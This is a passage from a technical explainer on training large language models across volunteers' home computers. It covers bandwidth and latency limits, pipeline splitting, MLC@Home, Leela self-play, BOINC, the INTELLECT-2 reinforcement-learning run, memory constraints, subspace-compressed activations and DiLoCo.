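At ten minutes per exchange, the run would be slower than training on a single GPU. A common rule for using a fixed amount of computing well is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for this model. The formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a batch size of about a million tokens, so the run would take 12,000 steps. With a ten-minute exchange at each step, that is 83 days, while one RTX 5090 could do the work in about six.

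Both calculations apply to plain data parallelism, with full-size gradients sent at every step. Epoch AI used them to explain why decentralised projects need other methods, and was optimistic that such methods could allow much larger runs.

### Activations

A node that holds the whole model keeps the activations in its own memory, but pipeline parallelism splits the model across nodes, so the activations for every token have to cross the network at each boundary between them.

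In the forward pass, d values per token cross the boundary, where d is the model's hidden dimension, or the width of its layers. The backward pass returns one gradient for each value. The model in *Agora* has a hidden dimension of 5,120 and works on sequences of 4,096 tokens. At 4 bytes per value, one sequence produces 84 megabytes of activations at each boundary. Sending them at 60 Mbit/s takes 11 seconds.

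A layer has roughly 12d² parameters. A node with L layers in the middle of the pipeline therefore does about 6 × 12d² × L FLOP per token. It sends 2ds bytes, half of them activations for the next node and half gradients for the previous one. Its compute intensity is

72Ld² ÷ 2ds = 36Ld/s FLOP per byte

With four layers per node, as in most of the *Agora* pipeline, each node does about 184,000 FLOP per byte moved. That is sixty times as much computation per byte as when nodes exchange gradients after every 4,096 tokens, but sixty times too little for the home card.

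This time the number of tokens cancels out, but the size of the model does not. Larger batches don't help, because every additional token brings its own activations. Avesani and colleagues explain that splitting the batch into smaller pieces changes when the data crosses a boundary, but not the total amount that crosses. Wider layers and more layers per node do help. Compression helps most. Avraham and colleagues shrank the activations about a hundredfold, which by this formula would raise the compute intensity to 18 million, just above what the card needs.

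Dividing up the layers also gives each node fewer gradients to exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which assumes consumer connections of 50 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s, describes pipeline parallelism as especially favourable for this reason. But nodes with copies of the same four layers still have to keep about 1.3 billion parameters in agreement. A full exchange would require each node to send 10 gigabytes, which would take 22 minutes at 60 Mbit/s.

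If nodes divide up a long text instead of the layers, each token's calculation may depend on earlier tokens that another node holds, so the nodes have to exchange intermediate results within every layer. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) measured the effect on training speed with an 800-million-parameter model, texts of 132,000 tokens and eight NVIDIA A100 chips. Without compression, training over 300 Mbit/s links was more than 20 times slower than over 100 Gbit/s links. The slower run would have taken an estimated 150 days or more to complete, so the researchers measured only its speed.

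### Latency

More bandwidth would not remove all of the waiting, because even a small message takes tens of milliseconds to travel from one continent to another. Much of that delay is the time light takes to travel through optical fibre, which is about 50 milliseconds for 10,000 kilometres.

A ring exchange repeats this delay in each of its 2(p − 1) rounds, because a node can't pass on a sum before receiving it. With 100 nodes and 50 milliseconds per message, the 198 rounds add about ten seconds, even if the gradient is tiny. The nodes can instead form a tree, adding up gradients on the way to the root and sending the total back down. This takes about 14 rounds, or 0.7 seconds, but Avesani and colleagues note that the links near the root can become bottlenecks, so trees suit small messages better than full gradients.

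Ten seconds hardly matters when an exchange takes 2.4 hours, but it matters much more once a project has reduced the amount of data it sends. The best evidence is the run in *Agora*, which compressed activations and sent far less data between copies. Bandwidth above the minimum for joining made no difference to the run's speed. Avraham and colleagues report that latency and the type of graphics card limited it.

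To deal with the delay, about 745 programs each sent one sequence at a time through the pipeline, so a node could work on some sequences while others were in transit. This works within a batch because the sequences don't depend on each other, but it can't remove the wait between steps in ordinary training.

Tensor parallelism has the most serious latency problem because the nodes must exchange results several times per layer. Epoch AI estimates that a step takes at least

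4 × number of layers × latency

For a model with 120 layers, latency adds about 4 milliseconds at the 9 microseconds typical of a data centre, and 24 seconds at 50 milliseconds. Epoch AI calculated that the largest model trainable in three months would have about 400 trillion parameters, assuming data-centre latency, batches of 4 million tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter. With 50-millisecond links, the same formula gives about 66 billion parameters. Extra machines or bandwidth would not raise that limit.

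### Input and shared state

Training does a lot of computation for each byte of text it reads, but the nodes also have to keep exchanging parameters and intermediate results. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 12 billion FLOP per byte of training text, so it would suit volunteers' computers far better than SETI@home did if the text were the only data to move. Counting the gradients lowers that figure to about 3,000 FLOP per byte. Traffic between machines also ruled out a grid for the Cornell crack simulation.

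A project training a language model over home connections can distribute the text much as BOINC distributes its input files. But it has to reduce how much data the nodes send each other and how often they have to wait for it.

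## Machine-learning jobs that need little communication

Some machine-learning jobs don't require machines to exchange gradients. Either each machine trains a whole network by itself, or volunteers produce the training data and somebody else does the training. Volunteers have done both for years.

### A million small networks

MLC@Home ran on BOINC from July 2020. It was set up to study how training data affects a network's parameters, and to learn whether comparison with known good networks could expose one trained on malicious data. This research needs a very large number of similar networks, each of which can train alone on one volunteer's computer.

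The first networks learned to imitate toy machines, simple programs that turn one sequence into another. According to MLC@Home's *Progress update*, the training data came from running random sequences through a toy machine and recording its output. Volunteers trained 10,000 networks for each of five machines, and then another 50,000 on modified versions. A third dataset has 10,000 networks for each of 100 machines, and a fourth has 750,000 networks trained on small image collections, such as handwritten digits. The counts on MLC@Home's status page total about 1.85 million networks by October 2022. MLC@Home (2021) reported more than 2,200 volunteers with 7,800 computers in a workshop presentation.

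The third dataset takes up 2.25 terabytes, according to MLC@Home's *DS3 Dataset of 1 million trained neural networks is available for download!*, or about 2.25 megabytes per network. A home connection with 60 Mbit/s of upload can send one network in 0.3 seconds. Although the whole dataset is about as large as the weights of a trillion-parameter model at two bytes each, the million separately trained networks don't form one large model, because each has learned to imitate only one toy machine.

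MLC@Home treated each network's parameters as coordinates and found that networks trained on the same data cluster together, while even a small change to the data moves them apart (Clemens, 2021, *MLDS*). It met its initial goals in October 2022, and its administrator closed the BOINC side in August 2025 because nobody had shown interest in continuing it.

The project had also hoped to support hyperparameter search, which trains many copies of a network differently to find which settings work best. This also suits BOINC because each copy can train independently. Federated learning, another item on the project's list, is harder because it combines updates from many machines into one model.

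### Self-play

Leela Zero, which plays Go, and Leela Chess Zero are volunteer computing projects that reproduce methods DeepMind developed for its own game-playing programs. According to Wikipedia's list of volunteer computing projects, the chess project launched in March 2018 and doesn't use BOINC.

A volunteer's machine downloads the current network and plays games against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It then uploads a record of the game, including the moves the search rated highest and the result. A central server computes all the gradients, training the network to predict those moves and the result, and publishes the improved version for the next games.

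Generating the games takes far more computing than training on them. For AlphaZero, which Leela Chess Zero is based on, DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate games and only a few dozen to train. The game records are also small. If evaluating a position takes 3 billion FLOP and the program evaluates 800 positions for each of 100 moves, a game takes 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP. With a 50-kilobyte record, that is almost 5 billion FLOP per byte sent, over 400 times what an RTX 5090 needs to avoid waiting on a 60 Mbit/s upload.

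Self-play can start from random parameters because even two very weak players produce games that one of them wins, and the network can learn from those results. The resulting programs are very strong, but their networks are small compared with language models, and the central server can train them without the volunteers' help.

### BOINC's own view

In slides from a BOINC workshop in May 2024, the project's developers considered whether volunteers could train larger models. They listed neural-network training alongside other parallel programs that normally run on identical, trusted computers with fast connections.

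*Using BOINC for AI* (Anderson, 2025), a page on the BOINC project's wiki, lists four obstacles: home computers are available only some of the time, vary in hardware and software, have slow connections, and are behind firewalls. BOINC has since added support for Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, and "sporadic apps", which get many computers to run a program at the same time. BOINC does not provide direct connections between volunteers' computers, but Anderson points to other open-source software that does.

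Anderson concludes that BOINC may be usable for some AI applications, but only after more research and development. He notes that a typical home computer can hold a model of about a billion parameters for training, while larger models would have to be divided. To keep fast computers from waiting for slow ones, he suggests either letting them work asynchronously or grouping computers of similar speed. He does not present a working system for training a large model.

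Bulk inference, which means running a finished model on many inputs, suits volunteer computing much better. Anderson's example is a model that recognises possible drugs and has to be run on hundreds of millions of molecules. If the model has a billion parameters, each token takes about 2 billion FLOP, so even at four bytes per token the job does 500 million FLOP per byte of input. Each volunteer has to download the model, about 2 gigabytes, only once.

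According to BOINC's *Docker app cookbook*, the easiest way to run Docker programs copies all input and application files into each job's directory, which is slow if the files are large. A project with big models would need BOINC's standard method instead.

Anderson is less enthusiastic about using a grid to answer queries in real time. It would be worthwhile only if enough queries arrived to keep thousands of computers busy. Otherwise, a data centre would be easier.

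### Reinforcement learning of language models

Developers usually start by training a language model to predict text, which is called pre-training. They can then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards success.

In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one, for example by comparing it with a known solution or testing the code it contains. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

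Generating the answers only requires running the model, so it suits a volunteer grid as long as the model fits on one node. A small cluster in one place can compute the gradients and update the weights, so no gradients have to cross home internet connections.

The nodes still need the updated weights, but if they waited for every update, they would be idle during both the training and the download. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets them continue with an older version, so the cluster trains on answers from a model that is a few steps out of date. These answers can still be useful, because a correct solution from a slightly older model is still correct. However, if the two versions drift too far apart, the updates can become unstable.

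### INTELLECT-2

The company Prime Intellect tried this with a 32-billion-parameter model and released the result in May 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a trusted cluster that did the training and a pool of contributed machines that generated the answers. Anyone could join the pool, so trusted validators checked the answers before the cluster used them. Epoch AI puts the number of nodes at more than 800, and in December 2025 still considered this the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run.

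Training started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The training set had 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems. In each round, the contributors generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and the cluster used these 4,096 answers to update the weights eight times.

Relay servers took 14 minutes on average to deliver new weights to the contributors. In the main run, another 29 minutes passed before enough checked answers had come back. The cluster needed about 21 minutes to train on one round, so it could train for two rounds in about the time it took to send out one version of the weights and collect its answers. By using answers from weights two rounds old, the cluster could keep working nearly all the time.

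Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested delays of up to four steps and found that the model learned as well as with no delay. That test used a model of 1.5 billion parameters and short answers, so it is only moderate evidence for a model twenty times larger. The larger models also had their own stability problems, and the team had to limit the size of updates to keep training from collapsing.

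Contributors supplied most of the computing. The paper puts the ratio of generation to training computing at 4.5 to 1 in its results and about 4 to 1 in its discussion, even though training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. Part of the explanation is that the project discarded groups in which every answer had the same score and kept generating until it had a full batch. Epoch AI adds that generation is slow for the amount of arithmetic it involves, because the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory. The ratio probably includes some of this waiting, because if the 4.5 to 1 figure counted only arithmetic, contributors would have generated more than 13 tokens for every token used in training.

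The model improved only slightly. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 64.8 to 64.9 on the 2025 AIME. It gained 1.7 points on a programming test and lost 1.9 on an instruction-following test. The team also tried to teach the model to think for a requested number of tokens, but it did not learn to do this reliably. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the modest gains to the extensive reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already received. The run is good evidence that the division of labour works, but it gives little indication of how much this method can improve a model.

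### Sending out new weights

A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A node with a 200 Mbit/s download needs this long to receive it:

64 × 10^9 × 8 bits ÷ (200 × 10^6 bits/s) = 2,560 seconds, or about 43 minutes

INTELLECT-2's average was faster because its transfers ran at about 590 Mbit/s. At 200 Mbit/s, a node's download would take as long as two rounds of training. Generating answers would take another 22 to 29 minutes, leaving the node three or four rounds behind, which is about the longest delay the team tested. A node with a median desktop connection, at 92 Mbit/s, would be more than five rounds behind.

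This is still much easier than exchanging gradients. The large transfer is a download rather than an upload, and nodes don't have to wait for each other. Each node uploads text, and does about 16 billion FLOP of computation per byte uploaded.

The project's servers carry a heavier load. If 800 nodes each downloaded every version, the relays would have to send 51 terabytes per round, or more than 300 Gbit/s. Prime Intellect could have reduced this by letting nodes pass weights to each other, but decided against it because contributors could then see each other's internet addresses.

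Two papers from 2026 show how to send much less data. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the weights a node uses don't change in a typical update. The trainer stores each weight as a 32-bit number, but nodes run the model with 16-bit numbers. In the usual 16-bit format, a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value tends to disappear in rounding. Reinforcement learning makes such small changes that this happens to nearly every weight. The trainer's copy still accumulates these changes, and a node receives the new value once their total is large enough to alter the rounded number.

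The trainer can therefore send only the changed values and their positions, and the node reconstructs exactly the same weights as from a full download. Miahi and Belilovsky tried this over the public internet with 7-billion-parameter models, one central training chip and anonymous volunteer nodes. The average update was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes. Accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points on both a mathematics and a programming test. Such a large gain may partly come from better formatting of answers, but it shows that the model kept learning.

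Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, found the same pattern in other models, including one with 72 billion parameters in which 1.85% of the weights changed. They cut the transfer for an 8-billion-parameter model by a factor of 79, and Miahi and Belilovsky report the same factor for their standard settings. Applied to INTELLECT-2's 64 gigabytes, it would leave about 0.8 gigabytes:

| Download speed | Full weights | Changes only |
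|---|---|---|
| 33.9 Mbit/s (worldwide, all devices) | 4.2 hours | 3.2 minutes |
| 92 Mbit/s (median desktop) | 93 minutes | 70 seconds |
| 200 Mbit/s | 43 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 375 Mbit/s (AT&T Fiber median) | 23 minutes | 17 seconds |

These estimates are for a single update. INTELLECT-2 made eight updates per round, which could roughly double the transfer, although its updates were smaller than those in the standard settings. A new node must still download the full weights once. Even so, bandwidth no longer looks like a serious obstacle to this kind of reinforcement learning.

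Memory remains an obstacle. The weights of INTELLECT-2's model alone would fill two RTX 5090s, and the node needs more space to keep track of the text it is generating. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* announcement says a machine with four RTX 3090 cards is enough. Those cards have 96 gigabytes of memory in total, and few volunteers have such a machine. Storing the weights with fewer bits would save memory, but the project's validators would detect the altered model and reject its answers.

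Larger runs in 2026 have used professional hardware. Ruan and colleagues describe how Cursor, a maker of programming software, used reinforcement learning to train Composer 2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. The training ran across three regions with graphics chips and four with ordinary processors, because no single region had enough capacity. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) also addresses the transfer of changed weights at the trillion-parameter scale. Sending only the changed weights makes the updates smaller, but each node still has to run the full model. At two bytes per parameter, a volunteer would need 65 RTX 5090s just to hold the weights of Composer 2.

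### Where the large model comes from

None of these jobs trained a large language model from scratch. MLC@Home and the Leela projects trained small networks, and INTELLECT-2 improved an existing large model.

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scores can't easily replace pre-training. A model with random parameters would answer every mathematics problem with nonsense, so all its answers would score zero and there would be nothing to reinforce. Even a capable model needs problems of suitable difficulty. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered set of problems, it barely improved until they removed those that were too easy or too hard.

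Prime Intellect's experiments also took far less computing than pre-training. Alibaba pre-trained the Qwen2.5 models, on which QwQ-32B builds, on as many as 18 trillion tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Prime Intellect's experiments lasted two weeks, enough for about 900 rounds. Assuming 10,000 tokens per answer, a high estimate, training would have taken about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Generating the answers would have taken 4.5 times as much, bringing the total to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 1% of the pre-training.

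That share could grow, since harder problems require more attempts for each success, and volunteers can make the extra attempts independently. A project can also start from a strong open-weight model (one whose developer has published the parameters), but it then depends on what developers choose to publish, unless it can do the pre-training itself.

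## Fitting a large model into small machines

Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. In standard mixed-precision training, the graphics card does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. The optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into updates, still keeps a 32-bit copy of every parameter because 16-bit rounding would erase small updates. The usual optimiser, AdamW, also stores two running averages per parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each update.

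| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | 8 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 | 16 GB | 144 GB |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 | 16 GB | 144 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 | 32 GB | 288 GB |
| Average of gradients | 4 | 32 GB | 288 GB |
| Average of squared gradients | 4 | 32 GB | 288 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB | 1,152 GB |

An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, according to Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, and an RTX 5090 has 32. At 16 bytes per parameter, these cards could hold 1.5 billion and 2 billion parameters respectively, leaving no room for anything else.

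Nodes also need memory for activations, which they must keep from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, put the memory for training a 2-billion-parameter model at 55 gigabytes per node, of which the items in the table would account for about 32. Activations take up much more memory when the texts are long. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, spread a model of similar size over eight chips, so each chip's share of the table's items was about 4 gigabytes. Peak memory rose from 9.7 gigabytes with texts of 8,000 tokens to 76 gigabytes with texts of 24,000.

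A node can discard most activations and recompute them by repeating the forward pass when the backward pass needs them. Avraham and colleagues do this for each node's whole share of the model. This adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third more arithmetic.

### Using main memory

A node needs the optimiser's 12 bytes per parameter only once per step, so it can keep them in main memory instead of on the graphics card. That leaves 4 bytes per parameter on the card, so a 24-gigabyte card can hold up to 6 billion parameters, but the node then needs 72 gigabytes of main memory for the optimiser's data.

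Avraham and colleagues used this method and required volunteers' machines to have at least 80 gigabytes of main memory, more than most home PCs have. The median contributor's machine had 504 gigabytes. Most of the graphics cards were consumer models, but many were probably in workstations or rented servers. The run is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary gaming PCs than it appears from the list of cards.

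A node can also keep all the parameters in main memory and load them onto the card a few layers at a time. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) compared this with dividing the layers among nodes. For four layers with a width of 4,096, loading from main memory was faster, taking 34 minutes per batch against 44. For four layers as wide as the 96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, loading from main memory was slower, taking 273 minutes against 168, and needed 190 gigabytes of main memory at its peak. A node that trains the whole model also has to synchronise all of it with other nodes.

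### Disk space and downloads

Disk space is a smaller problem, because no node needs the whole text collection. In *Agora*, the nodes with graphics cards stored no text. Programs called trainers stored the text and fed it into the pipeline, and they can run on computers without a graphics card.

Checkpoints, the saved copies from which a run can restart, take more space. Each needs the 32-bit weights and the optimiser's two averages, which total 12 bytes per parameter, or 96 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters and 864 gigabytes for 72 billion. Avraham and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, about 120 in all. Keeping them all would take around 12 terabytes, but a project can delete old checkpoints, and theirs used cloud storage rather than volunteers' disks.

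A new machine has to download the current training state before it can help. If it trains the whole model, it needs a full checkpoint, which at the median desktop speed of 92 Mbit/s takes 2.3 hours to download for a model with 8 billion parameters and 21 hours for one with 72 billion. If it trains only some of the layers, it can download just those. A volunteer's share in *Agora* was about 0.9 billion parameters, judging by the size of the messages that nodes exchanged. The checkpoint for that share would be 11 gigabytes and take 16 minutes to download at the same speed.

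### Splitting the model by layers

If each node holds only some of the layers, the nodes can combine the memory of their cards. With 24-gigabyte cards and without using main memory, one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model needs at least 6 cards, a 72-billion-parameter model needs 48, and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 450. Storing activations raises all of these numbers.

This only works if a single layer fits on a card. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an essay in favour of decentralised training by one of Agora's developers, points out that a layer of Llama 3 70B takes up only about 2 gigabytes. That figure covers only the 16-bit weights, and training the layer takes eight times as much, or 16 gigabytes, which still fits on a 24-gigabyte card. A layer as wide as those of Llama 3 405B has about 3.2 billion parameters and needs 51 gigabytes, so it would fit on such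 a card only if the node kept the optimiser's data in main memory. Long also notes that a node can calculate a layer in smaller pieces, one after another.

The drawback of splitting a model by layers is that nodes must send activations to each other. In *Agora*, the 4,096 × 5,120 activations for one sequence take up 84 megabytes, or 671 Mbit, without compression. Sending them takes 3.4 seconds on a 200 Mbit/s link, the minimum download speed for volunteers in that run. The median volunteer node needed only 0.28 seconds to compute its part of a forward or backward pass, so each uncompressed transfer at that speed would have taken twelve times as long as the computation. Storing each value in 8 bits instead of 32 would cut the transfer to 0.84 seconds, still three times as long as the computation.

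### The square-cube argument

Ryabinin and colleagues argue that this problem shrinks as models get larger. In their simplified example, a node multiplies an n × n input matrix by an n × n parameter matrix. This takes about n³ multiplications, but the node sends only the n² numbers in the result. Doubling n therefore multiplies the computation by eight and the traffic by four, a relationship they call the square-cube law.

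The compute intensity of a node in the middle of a pipeline is 36Ld/s FLOP per byte for L layers of width d and s bytes per value. If L stays the same, doubling the model's width doubles the computation per byte.

To test this, Ryabinin and colleagues put one layer on each server and connected the servers at 500 Mbit/s. They measured how much of the time the graphics chips, NVIDIA V100s, were busy:

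| Width of the layer | No added delay | 100 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (BERT base) | 18% | 3% |
| 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 82% | 60% |

Wider layers help, but they also take more memory. A layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, so the GPT-3 layer has nine times as many as the one of width 4,096 and needs 29 gigabytes for training. The argument depends on volunteers' memory growing with the model.

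If a node can hold only P parameters, the number of layers it can hold is P ÷ 12d². Putting this into the formula for compute intensity gives

36d/s × P ÷ 12d² = 3P/(ds) FLOP per byte

Now the width is in the denominator, so wider models do less computation per byte. For a node with 6 billion parameters and 4-byte values, the ratio falls from about 880,000 at a width of 5,120 to 275,000 at 16,384, the width of Llama 3 405B. Avraham and colleagues predict that communication will get easier as models grow, even if a project has to add pipeline stages. But their calculation fixes the number of layers per stage, so each node needs four times the memory when the width doubles.

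The square-cube law is correct, but it favours large models only on machines that can hold large layers. On a fixed set of home computers, the best case for bandwidth is a narrow, deep model with many layers per node.

The largest training run in *SWARM Parallelism* did not test the memory limit very hard either. It used 400 cloud machines with NVIDIA T4 cards, which the cloud provider could reclaim at any time, and its loss curve was similar to that of ordinary training on 128 A100 chips. The model needed as much arithmetic as one with 13 billion parameters, but each group of 16 layers shared one set of parameters, so the whole model had only 1.01 billion to store, which took 16 gigabytes before activations.

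Sharing parameters also helped with speed. In a separate test, the T4 machines with shared parameters reached 92% of the speed they would have had with a perfect network, compared with only 46% for ordinary layers. Even with sharing and 8-bit activations, a T4 needed about 320 Mbit/s of upload to stay fully busy, more than five times what a typical home connection provides.

### What more stages cost

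When a model outgrows its nodes, the project has to add stages, and each stage adds a delay. In *Agora*, a trainer sent activations to a node, waited for the result, and sent that to a node in the next stage, so volunteers did not pass activations directly to each other. Each sequence therefore needed one round trip per stage in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, network latency adds up to 0.7 seconds per sequence with seven stages and 10 seconds with 100.

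The delay does not slow the run if enough other sequences are in progress. The system completed about 41 sequences per second with 745 in progress, so each took about 18 seconds, including time spent waiting in queues. If the time per stage stayed the same, a sequence would take more than four minutes to pass through 100 stages. Keeping the same number of nodes busy at each stage would then require about 10,600 sequences in progress, five times as many as a whole batch contained.

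The project could use larger batches, but these become wasteful beyond the critical batch size. It could have fewer nodes per stage, but this would limit how many volunteers can help. Or it could start new sequences before the previous update is finished, but some gradients would then come from outdated parameters. Avraham and colleagues add that more trainers slow down the shared directory that nodes use to find each other.

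### Subspace networks

Compressing activations is harder than compressing gradients. When many nodes send slightly wrong gradients, the errors can partly cancel in the average, but an error in the activations passes into the next layer and affects everything after it. Ramasinghe and colleagues show that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. When they compressed activations a hundredfold, by sending either only the largest values or a low-rank approximation, an eight-layer model failed to converge. Rounding each value more coarsely can't achieve a hundredfold reduction, because 16-bit values can shrink at most sixteenfold, to one bit each.

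Their solution is to change the model so that its activations need fewer numbers in the first place. A point on a tilted sheet of paper has three coordinates in the room but only two on the sheet, and two are enough for anyone who knows where the sheet is. Subspace networks do the same with the thousands of numbers that describe each token:

1. A transformer layer adds its results to the activations it receives. The activations at any point are therefore the token's starting values (its embedding) plus everything the layers so far have added.
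2. Each layer makes two such additions, one from attention and one from its feed-forward part. Both pass through an output matrix, and every result is a weighted sum of that matrix's rows.
3. The method forces the rows of these matrices to lie in one subspace with k dimensions, where k is much smaller than the width d. All the additions then lie in that subspace too, and so does their sum.
4. Every node has a copy of the matrix U, which defines the subspace. The sender subtracts the embedding, multiplies the rest by U and sends the resulting k coordinates per token.
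5. The receiver multiplies the coordinates by the transpose of U and adds the embedding back. Apart from rounding, this restores the original activations exactly.

The backward pass uses the same compression. The nodes can omit any part of the gradient outside the subspace, because it would only push the output matrices out of the subspace, which the method does not allow.

Forcing the embeddings into the subspace as well made the model worse, because the embeddings of different tokens then had too little room to differ. Ramasinghe and colleagues therefore give each token a fixed part, which can point in any direction, and a trainable part inside the subspace. Every node stores the table of fixed parts from the start, so nodes only have to send the trainable part with the activations.

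In the original experiments, k was 40 and d was 4,096. Avraham and colleagues used about 51 dimensions out of 5,120, which cut the data per sequence from 671 Mbit to about 6.7 Mbit and the transfer time at 200 Mbit/s to 0.03 seconds. The same compression would give about 15 million FLOP per byte for a node with one layer as wide as those of Llama 3 405B. That is enough to keep an RTX 5090 busy on a 60 Mbit/s upload, if the node has the 51 gigabytes of memory the layer needs.

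### What the constraint does to the model

Ramasinghe and colleagues call the compression lossless in the sense that the receiver gets exactly what the sender had, but the model itself differs from an ordinary one. A layer can still read all 5,120 numbers for each token and do its internal calculations at full width, but it can change those numbers only along 51 directions, which it shares with nearly all the other layers.

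One reason to think a model can tolerate this constraint is that something similar happens without it. In an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model, the effective number of dimensions that the output matrices used fell sharply during training. This shows that each matrix uses few dimensions, but not that all the layers could use the same ones. Better evidence comes from comparing models trained with and without the constraint.

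Ramasinghe and colleagues' most informative comparison used a 640-million-parameter model trained on about 12 billion tokens, close to the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The constrained model's perplexity, for which lower values mean better predictions, was 12.53 on one text collection and 12.67 on another, against 12.61 and 12.79 for the ordinary model. In tests of larger models, a constrained model with 2 billion parameters processed 592 tokens per second over 80 Mbit/s links, while an ordinary model processed 603 over 100 Gbit/s links and 36 over the slow ones. Going from 8 to 16 layers opened no gap in quality between the constrained and ordinary models. An 8-billion-parameter model on 64 cards in four regions trained as fast as it did in a single region, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower.

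The run in *Agora* was much longer, but it didn't test whether the constraint makes a large model worse. Its loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run, but that run had the same constraint, so the comparison measures the effect of volunteers' machines and connections. Testing the constraint would require an ordinary model trained on the same 500 billion tokens.

Avraham and colleagues simplified the method. The original version needed a modified optimiser and a correction after each step, because AdamW adjusts every parameter by a different amount, which would push the output matrices out of the subspace. The newer version writes each output matrix as a smaller matrix times the transpose of U, and trains only the smaller one. In a test with about 1 billion parameters, the two versions had the same loss over 10,000 steps, but only the original had spikes in its gradients early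 on. The newer version also saves memory. The main model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an ordinary model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) uses this approach so that several small participants can together hold one copy of a model. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) calls the original version intrusive because of its common subspace, modified optimiser and fixed embeddings, and instead lets each stage learn its own subspace. The objection to the optimiser no longer applies to the version in *Agora*, but the other two still do.

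### Splitting by experts or blocks

Some models have layers made of many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Since experts work independently, a project can put them on different nodes. Max Ryabinin and Anton Gusev proposed this for volunteers' computers in 2020 with a system called Learning@home. The system has to send each token to the nodes that hold its experts. Ryabinin and colleagues later wrote that it needed connections of at least 1 Gbit/s and worked only with particular kinds of models.

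Zhang and colleagues avoid that traffic by giving every node a full copy of the weights but letting it train only some of the experts. The node needs no gradients or optimiser data for the experts it doesn't train. From time to time, the nodes exchange the experts they have trained. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 experts on 16 nodes, this cut memory from 55 to 35 gigabytes per node and communication by a third. The model performed about as well as centrally trained ones with similar computing budgets.

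A node learns less from its text, though, because many tokens go to experts it isn't training. To compensate, the method blends similar experts early in the run. The memory savings are also limited. By the paper's count, each parameter normally requires four stored values, and a node must still store one of the four for each parameter in the experts it doesn't train. Memory for parameters can therefore fall at most fourfold, however many nodes take part, and 35 gigabytes is already too much for an RTX 5090.

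*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) divides the training task as well as the model. Each block of layers learns separately to recover the correct output from a noisy version of it, and different blocks handle different amounts of noise. A node can train its block without exchanging activations with other nodes. In small tests that predicted text one byte at a time, three blocks of four layers reached a loss of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. Smaller blocks would fit more easily on small machines, but they did worse. In shorter runs with twelve layers in total, the loss was 2.20 with four layers per block and 2.73 with one.

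## Synchronising less often and sending less

In plain data parallelism, a node does 3b/s FLOP per byte it sends, where b is the number of tokens it processes per step and s is the number of bytes per value. The critical batch size limits b, so the two remaining ways to cut traffic are to synchronise less often and to send fewer bytes each time.

If a node takes H local steps (training steps on its own) between two synchronisations, it does H times as much arithmetic per exchange. If it also compresses what it sends by a factor of c, its compute intensity becomes

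6NbH ÷ (2Ns ÷ c) = 3bHc/s FLOP per byte

With 4,096 tokens per step and 4-byte values, 3b/s is about 3,000, while an RTX 5090 on a 60 Mbit/s upload needs 11 million. H × c therefore has to be about 3,600, which a project could reach with 500 local steps and sevenfold compression, or 30 local steps and 120-fold compression.

The formula covers only traffic, but both changes also affect what the model learns. Nodes' copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and compressing an update discards some of its information. The limit on H and c is the point at which the model gets noticeably worse.

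### DiLoCo

A team at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication training) in 2023. It adapts an older idea from federated learning, in which phones train copies of a model separately and a server averages them. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe one round:

1. Every node starts from the same parameters θ. Node m takes H local steps with AdamW on its own share of the text and ends up with parameters θₘ.
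2. The node calculates how far it has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
3. The nodes exchange these differences and average them to get Δ.
4. An outer step treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters. All nodes then start the next round from the result.

The outer step uses momentum, a running total v of past updates that keeps the model moving in directions on which successive rounds agree:

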